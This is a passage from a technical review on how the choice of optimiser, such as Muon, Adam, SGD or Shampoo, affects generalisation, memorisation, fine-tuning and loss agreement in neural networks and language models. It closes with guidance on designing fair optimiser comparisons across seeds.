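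A simplified model supports the connection. The classes fall into groups, as breeds of dog do, and each class has a feature of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and a feature of strength $b$ of its own, with $a \le b$. A linear classifier has to separate the groups from one another and the classes within each group. Let $\rho$ be the strength with which it separates groups, divided by the strength with which it separates classes within a group. For groups of $n$ classes, Muon without momentum and sign descent give

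$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2 n}{b^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{sign}} = 1 + \frac{a n}{b}.$$

With $a = b$ and 100 classes per group, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for sign descent. GD's ratio changes during training, but it is also larger than Muon's until the loss becomes extremely small. Ruan and colleagues prove that at equal training loss a smaller ratio means a larger average margin and a higher effective rank, provided there are many groups and many classes in each. Comparing at equal loss removes the effect of Muon's speed, which the experiments do not rule out. But the theorem applies to tasks where every class occurs in training and the correct answer depends on the fine distinctions that Muon strengthens. It does not cover cases such as the missing pairing, where the extra component is an error.

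### Rare classes and minority groups

Weak components are also worth learning when they belong to rare classes. Vasudeva and colleagues studied a linear classifier trained with squared error on classes of unequal size. The examples in each class scatter evenly around the class mean, and the means are perpendicular, so each class has its own component and the rarest class has the weakest.

Suppose three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, with means of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.125. By the time Spectral GD has learned 77% of the most common class's component, it has learned all of the rarest class's. At the same point, GD has learned only 53% of the rarest class's component. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that if the smallest class is rare enough, Spectral GD's lead on that class grows at least in proportion to training time until Spectral GD has fitted the class. The result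 also holds against a version of GD that always takes steps of the same length, so Muon's advantage does not come merely from taking larger steps. With enough training, however, GD reaches the same classifier as Spectral GD.

Their experiments fit this pattern, with the largest gains early in training. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time, networks trained with Muon learned to classify the digits whose colour didn't match sooner than networks trained with momentum versions of normalised GD and sign descent. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the classes had 20 times as many images as the others, networks trained with Muon were about 20% accurate on the rare classes after one pass through the data, compared with less than 10% for the other two methods. A small language model also learned both common and rare tokens faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam.

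Muon's advantage over Adam was less consistent than its advantage over SGD. On the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles, Muon led early but Adam ended at about the same worst-group accuracy. When pre-trained networks were fine-tuned, Adam matched Muon on the CelebA faces and beat it on the MultiNLI sentence pairs. Adam also did best on the rare classes when the CIFAR-10 experiment started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

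These experiments used a weaker form of Muon, with one round of the polynomial approximation instead of the usual five. One round changes the strengths of two directions from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.82 and 0.34, which are closer together but far from equal. The results may therefore understate the effect of full equalisation, whether that effect is positive or negative.

### How a high effective rank can help or harm

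Dragutinović and colleagues treat high effective rank as a sign of memorisation, and Ruan and colleagues treat it as a sign of rich features. Both can be right, because the number of directions a network uses doesn't determine whether those directions are useful.

In the example with two input and two output channels, GD finds a table with an effective rank of 1, and Spectral GD finds one with an effective rank of 2. The second direction is harmful because the correct output for the missing pairing is 1. If the correct output were −1, the same training data would lead GD to the wrong answer and Spectral GD to the right one. The three training pairings do not indicate which output is correct.

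The two studies also measured different things. Dragutinović and colleagues examined a weight matrix in the seven-channel task, where the true mapping needed four directions, so any further direction could only encode something specific to particular pairings. Ruan and colleagues examined activations in networks that had to distinguish a thousand kinds of object or predict varied text. A direction that contributes little to the original task, such as one for petal shape, may be what a later flower classifier needs.

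Even on natural images, effective rank does not reliably predict robustness. In ViT-S, SGD's activations had nearly twice the effective rank of Adam's, yet the SGD network was five points less accurate on corrupted images and four points less on car models. Muon had both higher effective rank and better results in these experiments, but the comparison between SGD and Adam suggests that rank alone is not the cause.

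### Designing optimisers for the solutions they reach

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should design optimisers to reach solutions with particular properties, even if this makes them somewhat slower. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser helps determine which of those functions training can reach.

One of their examples concerns forgetting, since a network that learns several tasks in turn often gets worse at the earlier ones. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo from identical starting weights, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three tasks at the end of training. Because they stopped training on each task according to its test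 error, they attribute the advantage to less forgetting.

Shampoo's hidden activations had a lower effective rank than those of SGD and AdamW. This is surprising because Shampoo without its accumulated history takes the same step as Spectral GD, which produced the higher rank in the seven-channel task. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD changes many weights to fix the same error, overshoots and then corrects, which spreads the activations over more directions than necessary. Shampoo treats the weights jointly, which avoids some of this wasted movement. We can't assume, then, that equalising the directions of an update always raises the effective rank. The task, the accumulated history and the point at which training stops may all affect the result.

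In a second experiment, a network learned pairs of digits one after another, with one pass through the data for each pair. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate. With Shampoo, it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs, and its activations for different digits overlapped less. These experiments test whether a network keeps what it has learned, not whether it extrapolates. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method.

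Their other example is an optimiser that tends to produce sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero and can be removed. It multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's current size. If the power is one, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights tend to stay small unless the network needs them. An earlier method, Powerpropagation, encouraged sparsity by rewriting each weight as a power of another variable. Changing the optimiser has a similar effect without rewriting the weights. Training becomes slower and needs more careful tuning, but the network is easier to compress.

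Pascanu and colleagues consider the objection that there may be no need to design optimisers for this purpose, since rewriting the weights can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. They accept the equivalence but reply that some preferences are easier to express through the optimiser. Someone who fine-tunes a large pre-trained model usually can't change its architecture, but can still choose how to train it.

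Another counterargument is that people should not build biases into a learning system by hand, because they may choose the wrong ones, and the system could learn what it needs from data. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every optimiser already has biases, whether or not anyone chose them, so it is better to understand them and use them deliberately. The missing pairing supports this reply, since the data fit both answers and the optimiser has to favour one. It also supports part of the objection, because an engineer who doesn't know the correct answer has no basis for choosing the optimiser.

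Dragutinović and colleagues used AdamW to train the transformer with the missing skip, but released the weights in stages, one head at a time and gradually within each head, to imitate the order in which GD learns. The network then learned the unseen skip, which it had not done with ordinary AdamW, although success depended strongly on the learning rate. The same schedule did not work with Muon, because orthogonalising the update mixes the weights that the schedule is meant to keep separate.

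## Whether the effect appears in language models

The results on unseen pairings and the missing skip came from networks that train in minutes. Language models learn from billions of words, and developers compare them mainly by their average loss on held-out text. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 37% gives a loss of about 1, and a probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3. Two models with the same average loss could still differ in what they can do.

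### Equal loss, different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave an early reason to expect such differences. They pretrained models (gave them their first, general training) to fill in missing words in artificial text, some of it generated by a random grammar. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until the loss was close to that minimum. They then tested whether a linear classifier could identify grammatical categories from each model's internal activations.

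A model with 235 million weights had a loss of 3.204 and scored 89.9% on one of these tests. A second model with the same architecture, trained with an added objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks, had a loss of 3.206 and scored 83.1%. A table of the exactly correct word probabilities has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but a classifier that read only those probabilities scored 71.2%. Perfect predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model represents the grammar in a usable form.

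Scores on downstream tasks also kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute this to the noise in small batches. More than one word can often fill the gap, so different batches give different gradients even at a minimum. They prove that under SGD this noise slowly moves the weights along the set of minima towards flatter ones, where the loss has less total curvature. The ordinary model's curvature was less than half that of the deliberately spoiled one.

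However, they trained all these models with AdamW, and changed only the length of training, the model's size and the objective. Their experiments show that models with equal loss can differ, but don't test whether switching optimisers causes such differences. They also note that models trained on real text are still far from the lowest possible loss.

### Predicting the loss on one dataset from another

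Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for the language-model counterpart of the straight lines that Miller and colleagues had found for image classifiers. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training), they compared each model's loss on one dataset, $L_x$, with its loss on another, $L_y$. The points mostly followed a curve of the form

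$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y .$$

Here $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the estimated lowest losses that models trained on a given body of text can reach on the two datasets, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted parameters. A training change that only makes a model better or worse overall moves it along the curve, while one that affects how learning carries over from one kind of text to another puts it on a different curve.

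Changing the training text had by far the largest effect. For example, one Mamba model was trained on The Pile, a mixed collection of text, and another on C4, a collection of web pages. They had almost the same loss on educational web pages, 3.32 and 3.31, but their losses on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, were 3.23 and 2.94. Replacing Mamba with Llama, a transformer, changed these two HellaSwag losses by only 0.03 and 0.01. Architecture sometimes had a larger effect than this. After training on the educational pages, Mamba and Llama had the same loss on such pages, but their losses on a set of easy science questions were 5.27 and 5.73.

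Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that optimiser settings have a negligible effect on the curves. They tried two optimisers (Adam and AdamW), two learning rates (0.0003 and 0.003), two strengths of weight decay (0.033 and 0.1) and two learning rate schedules. One schedule lowered the learning rate gradually, and the other held it steady before lowering it at the end. They excluded the Adam runs because most failed to converge, so their conclusion applies only to different settings of AdamW. They did not test SGD or Muon.

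### Whether optimisers agree on which tokens are hard

A much more direct comparison of optimisers came in September 2026 from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. Two models with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ have *relative generalisation invariance* if, for any two tokens $d$ and $d'$ in their contexts,

$$L(\theta, d) - L(\theta, d') = L(\theta', d) - L(\theta', d').$$

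This is the same as saying that one model's loss is lower than the other's by the same amount on every token. Suppose three models have these losses on three tokens:

| Token | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Second | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Third | 6.00 | 5.93 | 6.46 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Models A and B satisfy the definition because B's loss is 0.07 lower than A's on every token. Model C has the same average loss as B, but its loss is much lower than A's on the first token and higher on the third, so A and C do not satisfy the definition.

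Real models satisfy the definition only approximately. To measure how closely, Zhang and colleagues divided about 21 million tokens of held-out text into batches of 1,024 and calculated each model's average loss on every batch. If $a$ and $b$ are the two models' lists of batch losses, the agreement between them is

$$r = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b)} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a - b)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b)} .$$

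It equals 1 when the gap between the models is constant.

Researchers trained models with 124 million weights on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using six optimisers. Adam, Lion and Adam-mini work mainly with individual weights, while Muon, Soap and Scion use the matrix structure of a layer. All six started from the same weights, saw the same data in the same order and had separately tuned learning rates. After 2,000 steps, every optimiser's agreement with Adam was above 0.95, even in the worst of ten runs. At 10,000 steps, Muon's loss was 0.07 below Adam's on both easy and hard batches, according to a line fitted to the batch losses.

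The gap is roughly constant across batches but shrinks during training. Muon's average lead over Adam fell from 0.138 at step 2,000 to 0.040 by step 10,000 (a separate measurement from the fitted line). The agreement also held for models with 0.7 and 4.5 billion weights, though Zhang and colleagues compared only Adam and Muon at those sizes. Using other learning rates, momentum settings, starting weights and attention designs changed when the agreement appeared but did not prevent it. Training the two models on different text did prevent it. Agreement stayed below 0.95 when one model trained on FineWeb and the other on scientific papers or computer code, even if both used Adam.

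Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with Adam and Muon had different weights when they reached the same validation loss. They measured the difference with cosine similarity, which is 1 for weight vectors that point in the same direction. The two models started with identical weights, but by a loss of 3.59 the similarity of their weights had fallen to 0.38. Their internal activations also diverged. This makes it unlikely that the optimisers were following the same path at different speeds.

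### What the agreement leaves open

The threshold of 0.95 is less strict than it sounds, because some tokens are much harder to predict than others, and any two reasonable models will mostly agree on which ones. Models A and C in the example have an agreement of 0.98, although their losses differ by 0.60 on the first token and 0.46 on the third. They would also pass Zhang and colleagues' second test, which requires the remaining discrepancy between the models to be below 0.05.

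Averaging over 1,024 tokens can also hide differences. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5 million single tokens and again found high agreement, so averaging does not fully explain the result. But overall agreement on single tokens can be high despite large differences on a small share of them.

Models should also agree on ordinary text because some words are easier to predict from their context than others. As models improve, their probabilities should approach the true ones, so their losses on each token should become more alike. Zhang and colleagues try to rule out an explanation of this kind by training a model on individual examples, where its loss falls to about 0.001. They conclude that almost none of the usual loss comes from unpredictability in the text itself. But this test only shows that a model can memorise an answer, which is possible even when the answer was unpredictable,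 as with the result of a fair coin toss.

They also prove that GD, simplified Adam and simplified Muon satisfy the definition exactly in a two-layer linear network. The theorem assumes that every component of the target has the same strength, but GD and Muon differ most when strengths are unequal. Under its other assumptions, all inputs of the same length also have the same loss at every step, so both sides of the equation are zero. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the optimisers agree on real text, where patterns vary greatly in strength.

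SGD was not one of the six optimisers. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) also left out plain SGD in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, where they trained 2,900 models and ranked optimisers by validation loss. This matters because the largest difference on small tasks was between SGD and the other optimisers. Adam and Muon both failed on the unseen skip, so agreement between them does not conflict with the small-task result.

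### Text unlike the training data

Agreement weakened as the test text became less like the training text. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on FineWeb and tested them on four other sources. Agreement stayed high on C4, which also consists of web pages. It was lower on scientific papers from ArXiv and on computer code, though it generally rose during training. No clear agreement emerged on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

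These tests of the smaller models compared the Adam baseline with a model that had a different attention design and often a different optimiser too, so the optimiser was not always responsible for the disagreement. But the Adam and Muon models with 0.7 billion weights showed the same pattern, agreeing most on C4 and less on papers and code.

A set of results from Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, suggests that the gap can also change in size from one kind of text to another. They pretrained the small language model GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, once with AdamW and once with Muon. Before any further training, they measured both models' loss on four kinds of text:

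| Text | AdamW | Muon | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
| Programming tasks | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |
| Instructions and answers | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Mathematical problems | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |

Across the four rows, Muon's lead was seven to nine times larger on the less familiar text, so Muon did not lower every token's loss by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues' agreement measure would not detect this, because it subtracts each model's average loss on a test set before comparing the models. A single pair of small models is limited evidence, but the result is consistent with Muon's lead on text with typing errors. It also shows that two models can differ slightly on familiar text and much more on less familiar text.

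### How quickly loss falls with more data

Optimisers may also differ in how much they gain from extra data. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, studied this with seven optimisers: SGD, Adam, three methods in between, Muon and sign descent. They trained a single layer that chooses among 128 classes, similar to the last layer of a language model, rather than a full language model. The layer learned to copy the choices of a fixed "teacher" layer and saw new examples at every step.

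They split the loss into two parts. The first arises because the weights are still too small for the model to be confident, and the second because the weights point in a slightly wrong direction. Under SGD, both parts fell roughly as the number of steps to the power −1/3. Under Adam, the first fell faster, with an exponent of −0.48, and the second fell much more slowly, with an exponent of −0.08.

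When they tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, most of this difference disappeared. In a simplified version of their theory, with a fixed batch size, learning rate $\eta$ and $D$ examples, the two parts are proportional to

$$(\eta D)^{-1/(3-q)} \quad\text{and}\quad \eta^{2/(3-q)}\, D^{-(1-q)/(3-q)},$$

where $q$ depends on the optimiser and is 0 for SGD. A larger learning rate reduces the first part and increases the second. The best choice keeps the two in a fixed proportion, which requires $\eta$ to be proportional to $D^{-q/3}$. Substituting this into either expression gives

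$$L_{\text{best}} \propto D^{-1/3},$$

and $q$ has dropped out. With any of these optimisers, then, halving the loss takes about eight times as much data.

The measured exponent was within 2.5% of one third for six of the seven optimisers. Sign descent matched this exponent only when Lee and colleagues also tuned the batch size. The optimisers still differed by a constant factor, so one could need less data than another to reach the same loss.

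Published estimates for real language models range from 0.28 to 0.37, which includes one third, but Lee and colleagues did not test a network with several layers. Their test examples also came from the same distribution as the training examples. Networks trained with two different optimisers could improve at the same rate on such examples and still make different predictions on unfamiliar ones.

### Reasoning tests and fine-tuning

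Tests of reasoning are closer to the abilities in question than average loss is. *Nexus*, a 2026 paper on a training method of the same name, compares AdamW and Muon on models with 3 billion weights. It reports an average accuracy of 37.1% with AdamW and 39.4% with Muon on eight tests, including reasoning, mathematics and code. Muon scored higher on six of the eight.

Muon also had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, 1.577 against 1.606, and the paper attributes Muon's better scores mainly to this. The comparison can't confirm that, because it has no Muon model with the same loss as the AdamW model. The Nexus method had nearly the same pretraining loss as AdamW but scored about as well as Muon. A change in training can therefore improve results on these tests without changing the loss much.

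The choice of optimiser can also matter when a developer fine-tunes a model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning usually makes a model forget some of what it learned before. Liu, Wang and Zhang measured learning in GPT-2 by the loss on the new task, and forgetting by the loss on the original web text. They tried many learning rates, since a smaller one generally causes less forgetting but also less learning. For the same amount of learning, models forgot least when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain them, whether that was AdamW or Muon. AdamW also did best on Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model pretrained with AdamW.

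Their explanation concerns the pretrained model's activations on its old data. If $x$ is the input to a layer and $\Delta W$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the layer's weights, forgetting is roughly proportional to the average of $\|\Delta W x\|^2$. AdamW tends to produce sparse activations, with a few large entries and many small ones, and an Adam-like step disturbs a model with such activations less. For example, the vectors $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ have the same length, but if the step raises all four weights into a unit by 0.01, the unit's output changes by 0.01 for the first vector and by 0.02 for the second.

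*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also reports that switching optimisers disrupts what a model learned in pretraining, and that LoRA, which restricts each change to a small number of directions, reduces the damage. In the experiments of Liu, Wang and Zhang, LoRA did not remove the advantage of keeping the same optimiser, and ordinary fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate gave a better balance of learning and forgetting.

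In the largest of these fine-tuning studies, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million weights and fine-tuned them about 29,000 times in total. AdamW was consistently better for fine-tuning models pretrained with AdamW, which fits the rule about keeping the same optimiser, but neither optimiser was consistently better for models pretrained with Muon.

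Their main result is that a model with a lower pretraining loss can behave worse after fine-tuning. When they tuned each optimiser for pretraining loss, Muon always reached a lower loss than AdamW. Muon's models also learned new tasks with less forgetting when there was little pretraining data, but with enough data, models pretrained with AdamW did better. For fine-tuning on mathematical questions, this reversal came at 320 tokens per weight in the smallest models but at only 10 in the largest. Optimiser comparisons often use about 20, and developers now tend to train on more, so the reversal could affect models in practical use. It would also explain why Ruan and colleagues, who used less data, found an advantage for Muon after fine-tuning.

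Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how easily small disturbances change a model's answers. A model scores each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 2, the *margin-to-spread ratio* is $(10 - 2)/2 = 4$. If the wrong scores had a standard deviation of 4, the ratio would be 2, and random changes to the scores could more easily put a wrong token first.

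In their language models, this ratio was higher for Muon with little data and higher for AdamW with a lot. They also studied a single weight matrix that stores $N$ random facts in $d$ dimensions. After one training step, GD's ratio divided by Muon's rises with $N/d$ once $N/d is large enough, and approaches $3\pi/8$, or about 1.18. The proof covers one step of GD, not AdamW or a full training run. Simulations with 10,000 steps gave the same trend.

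These experiments show that the optimiser with the lower average loss can do worse on a property that matters later. Like the earlier transfer tests, they don't measure extrapolation.

### Memorising shuffled text

Liu, Wang and Zhang also looked for the tendency to memorise that Dragutinović and colleagues had seen in small networks. They trained language models on a mixture of ordinary passages and passages with their tokens randomly shuffled. Grammar and meaning can help a model recall an ordinary passage, but it can recall a shuffled one only by rote. They gave each model 128 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it continued the passage exactly.

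| Optimiser | Ordinary, next token | Ordinary, next 8 tokens | Shuffled, next token | Shuffled, next 8 tokens | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 44.8% | 65.0% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 49.8% | 55.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 93.4% | 60.3% | 32.9% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Language models trained with Muon recalled more shuffled text and less ordinary text than those trained with any other optimiser, and SGD had the opposite effect. The Muon models also began to memorise shuffled passages earlier in training. This fits the account from small networks, in which Muon strengthens weak signals. A shuffled passage gives a weak signal because it shares little with any other passage.

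The experiment includes one of the few direct comparisons with SGD in a language model, and the differences are large. But all the passages came from the training data, so even the scores on ordinary text measure recall, not the ability to apply a rule to something new. The models also stopped at very different training losses, so those trained with SGD might have memorised more of the shuffled text if they had trained for longer.

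Liu, Wang and Zhang suggest that memorisation explains why Muon lost its early lead when they used it for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Muon stayed clearly ahead of AdamW on instructions, but was only slightly ahead on programming and slightly behind on mathematics. Mathematics depends more on learning new patterns, and fine-tuning offers few examples to learn them from. The shuffled-text experiment makes this explanation plausible but does not test it on mathematical problems.

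### How small tasks and language models could both be right

One hypothesis is that average loss hides differences in rare skills. If a skill affects one token in a thousand, and a model without it has a loss 3 higher on each of those tokens, that model's average loss is only 0.003 higher, less than a tenth of the gap between Adam and Muon at step 10,000. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of about 3, the model's agreement with one that has the skill can still be above 0.999. The two models would look almost the same on both measures, even though one fails whenever it needs the skill.

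The other part of the hypothesis is that web text contains most common patterns in many forms, so few common rules are completely unseen. In the small tasks, the training data left the right answer open. If the data include all four pairings in a two-by-two table, GD and Muon both learn the correct table despite their different biases. On this view, the choice of optimiser would mainly affect what a model learns about rules that the text covers only in part.

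The evidence for the first part is indirect. Li and colleagues found that pretraining loss does not show how well a model resists forgetting, but that is a different property from having a rare skill. The second part predicts the weaker agreement on scientific papers, code and random tokens, but one would also expect this if models simply become less reliable on unfamiliar text. None of these studies removed every example of a rule from ordinary text and then tested models trained with different optimisers on that rule.

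The optimiser's effect might also appear on inputs longer than those in training, since a model may have learned a rule only for the lengths it has seen. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the length of their training sequences from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens and found no change in the loss-to-loss curves. But they trained all those models with AdamW, so the result doesn't show whether models trained with SGD or Muon would handle longer inputs differently.

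## How to test a model beyond its training data when the optimiser may matter

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. The optimiser influences which of these models an engineer gets, but so does the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Two networks trained with the same optimiser can therefore differ in this way, so a comparison of optimisers has to separate the optimiser's effect from the seed's.

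### Equal on ordinary tests, different elsewhere

One example from D'Amour and colleagues uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine $\beta - 1/D$ but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. The growth rate is 0.1 per day both when $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. The two curves coincide at first, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and 1.5% in the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$.

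They then trained groups of networks that differed only in small ways, usually the seed, and gave them *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to reveal a specific weakness. The groups included 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on 300 million images. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, giving 100 networks. Within each group, accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly the same, but accuracy on some stress tests varied much more. Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide to which copy would do well on the stress tests. Among the BERT networks, its rank correlation with accuracy on one grammar test was only 0.07.

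In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used the same grammar test on 100 fine-tuned copies of a single BERT model. The task is to say whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a network that only checks for shared words will answer that it does.

Some of the variation between seeds is luck that comes from using a limited set of test questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan then removed this luck from the results of 1,000 ImageNet classifiers to estimate how much their true accuracy varied, and found real differences mainly on shifted images. In a recent example from speech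 recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted one model with six seeds and tested it on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many speakers.

| Networks | Measure, in percentage points | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | standard deviation of accuracy | 0.1 | 2.4 (pixelated images) |
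| 30 BiT (D'Amour and colleagues) | standard deviation of accuracy | 0.1 | 1.9 (altered contrast) |
| 1,000 ResNet-18 (Jordan) | standard deviation of true accuracy | 0.03 | 0.26 (sketches) |
| 100 BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | best minus worst accuracy | 1.2 | 66.2 (subject and object swapped) |
| 6 speech models (Ginjala and colleagues) | highest minus lowest word error rate | 0.04 | 8.57 (Common Voice) |

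The speech model with the lowest error on familiar recordings had the highest error on Common Voice.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which using a misleading shortcut improves performance on the training data, so that every good model should fail in the same way. Variation between seeds is evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation doesn't rule it out. In the banded data of Shah and colleagues, for example, either kind of feature would have fitted perfectly, but every network relied on the simple one. D'Amour and colleagues expected changes to other parts of training, including the optimiser, to reveal more variation than changes of seed, but they did not test optimisers.

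### A comparison, step by step

In an invented example, an engineer wants to know whether optimiser A or optimiser B makes a small transformer better at adding numbers longer than any it was trained on. The engineer should first specify that training uses numbers of up to 10 digits and the test uses 11 to 20, so the test measures extrapolation in length. The result might not apply to unseen combinations of digits or to sums written out in words. In D'Amour and colleagues' language experiments, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated.

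The test has to include cases outside the range of the training data. For a network trained on short sums, a random tenth of those sums is not enough, and neither are long sums if some also appear in the training set. The test should also distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that uses a simpler shortcut. In the number-circle task of Dragutinović and colleagues, copying the number from eight positions earlier gave the right answer without any arithmetic. A network that can carry a digit across only a few places will still get many random sums right, so the test needs sums with long carries, such as 999,999,999,999 + 1. Pairs of related questions also help. For example, swapping the two numbers should not change the answer.

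The engineer should also train one network on sums of every length, to check that the architecture can do the task at all. If it can't, both optimisers will fail because of the architecture.

Each optimiser needs its own search over learning rate, momentum and weight decay, with the same number of trials and the same amount of compute. Giving one optimiser the learning rate that suits another would mostly test whether they happen to need the same one. If the best value is at the edge of the search range, the range is too narrow. An optimiser with more settings is harder to tune, so it is useful to report the best result after 10, 20 and 50 trials as well as at the end. The search also needs a stated upper limit on Adam's $\epsilon$, because a large value makes Adam behave like SGD with momentum. For Muon, the search should include the settings of the second optimiser, which trains the weights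 that Muon does not.

The architecture, starting weights and order of the training examples should be the same for A and B, as they were in the language-model experiments of Zhang and colleagues. But pairing each run with A to a run with B in this way may not remove much randomness. Jordan reproduced an earlier finding that changing one bit of the starting weights can make two runs differ as much as using two separate seeds, although this depended on the length of training. The engineer should also repeat the comparison with another scale of starting weights, since the scale can favour one optimiser.

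Comparing optimisers A and B requires two tests, one at equal training loss and one at each optimiser's own stopping point, chosen on validation data similar to the training data. The second test is closer to what a user would get. If B does better only in that test, its network may have learned the task more thoroughly, whereas a lead at equal loss is better evidence of a different implicit bias. For the test at equal loss, it is better to run a shorter schedule that ends at the chosen loss than to use a network saved halfway through a longer run. The saved network has not yet had its learning rate reduced, and that reduction can itself affect the solution.

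The engineer should also vary the strength of the shift, here by testing at 11, 12, 14, 16 and 20 digits. In the experiment with digits and a spurious pixel, the ranking of the optimisers changed as the pixel became brighter, so testing at only one brightness would have missed this.

Finally, the report should give every seed's score. An average of 61% could mean that every run scored about 61%, or that half scored 95% and half 27%. The second pattern is plausible because, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work on McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks found that the networks using grammar and the networks relying on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss.

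### How many seeds are enough

Suppose that in this invented experiment A averages 61% on the long sums, with a standard deviation of 6 points between seeds, and B averages 68%, with a standard deviation of 5. With $n$ independent seeds for each optimiser, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{n} + \frac{5^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{61}{n}} .$$

With five seeds for each optimiser, the standard error of the gap is 3.5 points. A 95% interval with so few runs extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, so the gap is 7 ± 8 points, and B may be anywhere from 1 point worse to 15 points better. With 20 seeds, the standard error would be 1.75 points and the multiplier about 2.0, giving a gap of 7 ± 3.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points, the engineer needs about 11 seeds for each optimiser.

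Pairing runs by seed narrows the interval if seeds that score well with A also tend to score well with B. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to about ± 6.9 for five pairs and ± 2.6 for 20.

Halving the gap you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of seeds you need. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training language models to reason in Greek, estimates that it would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Checking the seeds overturned five conclusions already written down for that study. The number needed also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation of accuracy across five fine-tuning seeds was 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 points on another (reported as variances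 of 18.2 and 0.07).

More test examples can't replace more seeds. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged one of their test sets from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The uncertainty from the choice of recordings fell by a factor of nine, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. More seeds don't cover every source of chance either, because the search over settings may have found unusually good ones for one optimiser by luck. A thorough test repeats the search too.

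### Choosing settings without leaking the test

The search needs a score to maximise, and both obvious choices have problems. If the engineer picks the settings that do best on the long sums, those sums have influenced the model and no longer test how it handles unseen lengths. The best of many noisy scores is also likely to be too high. If the engineer uses short sums instead, nearly every setting may score 99%, and the small differences between them may have little to do with performance on longer sums.

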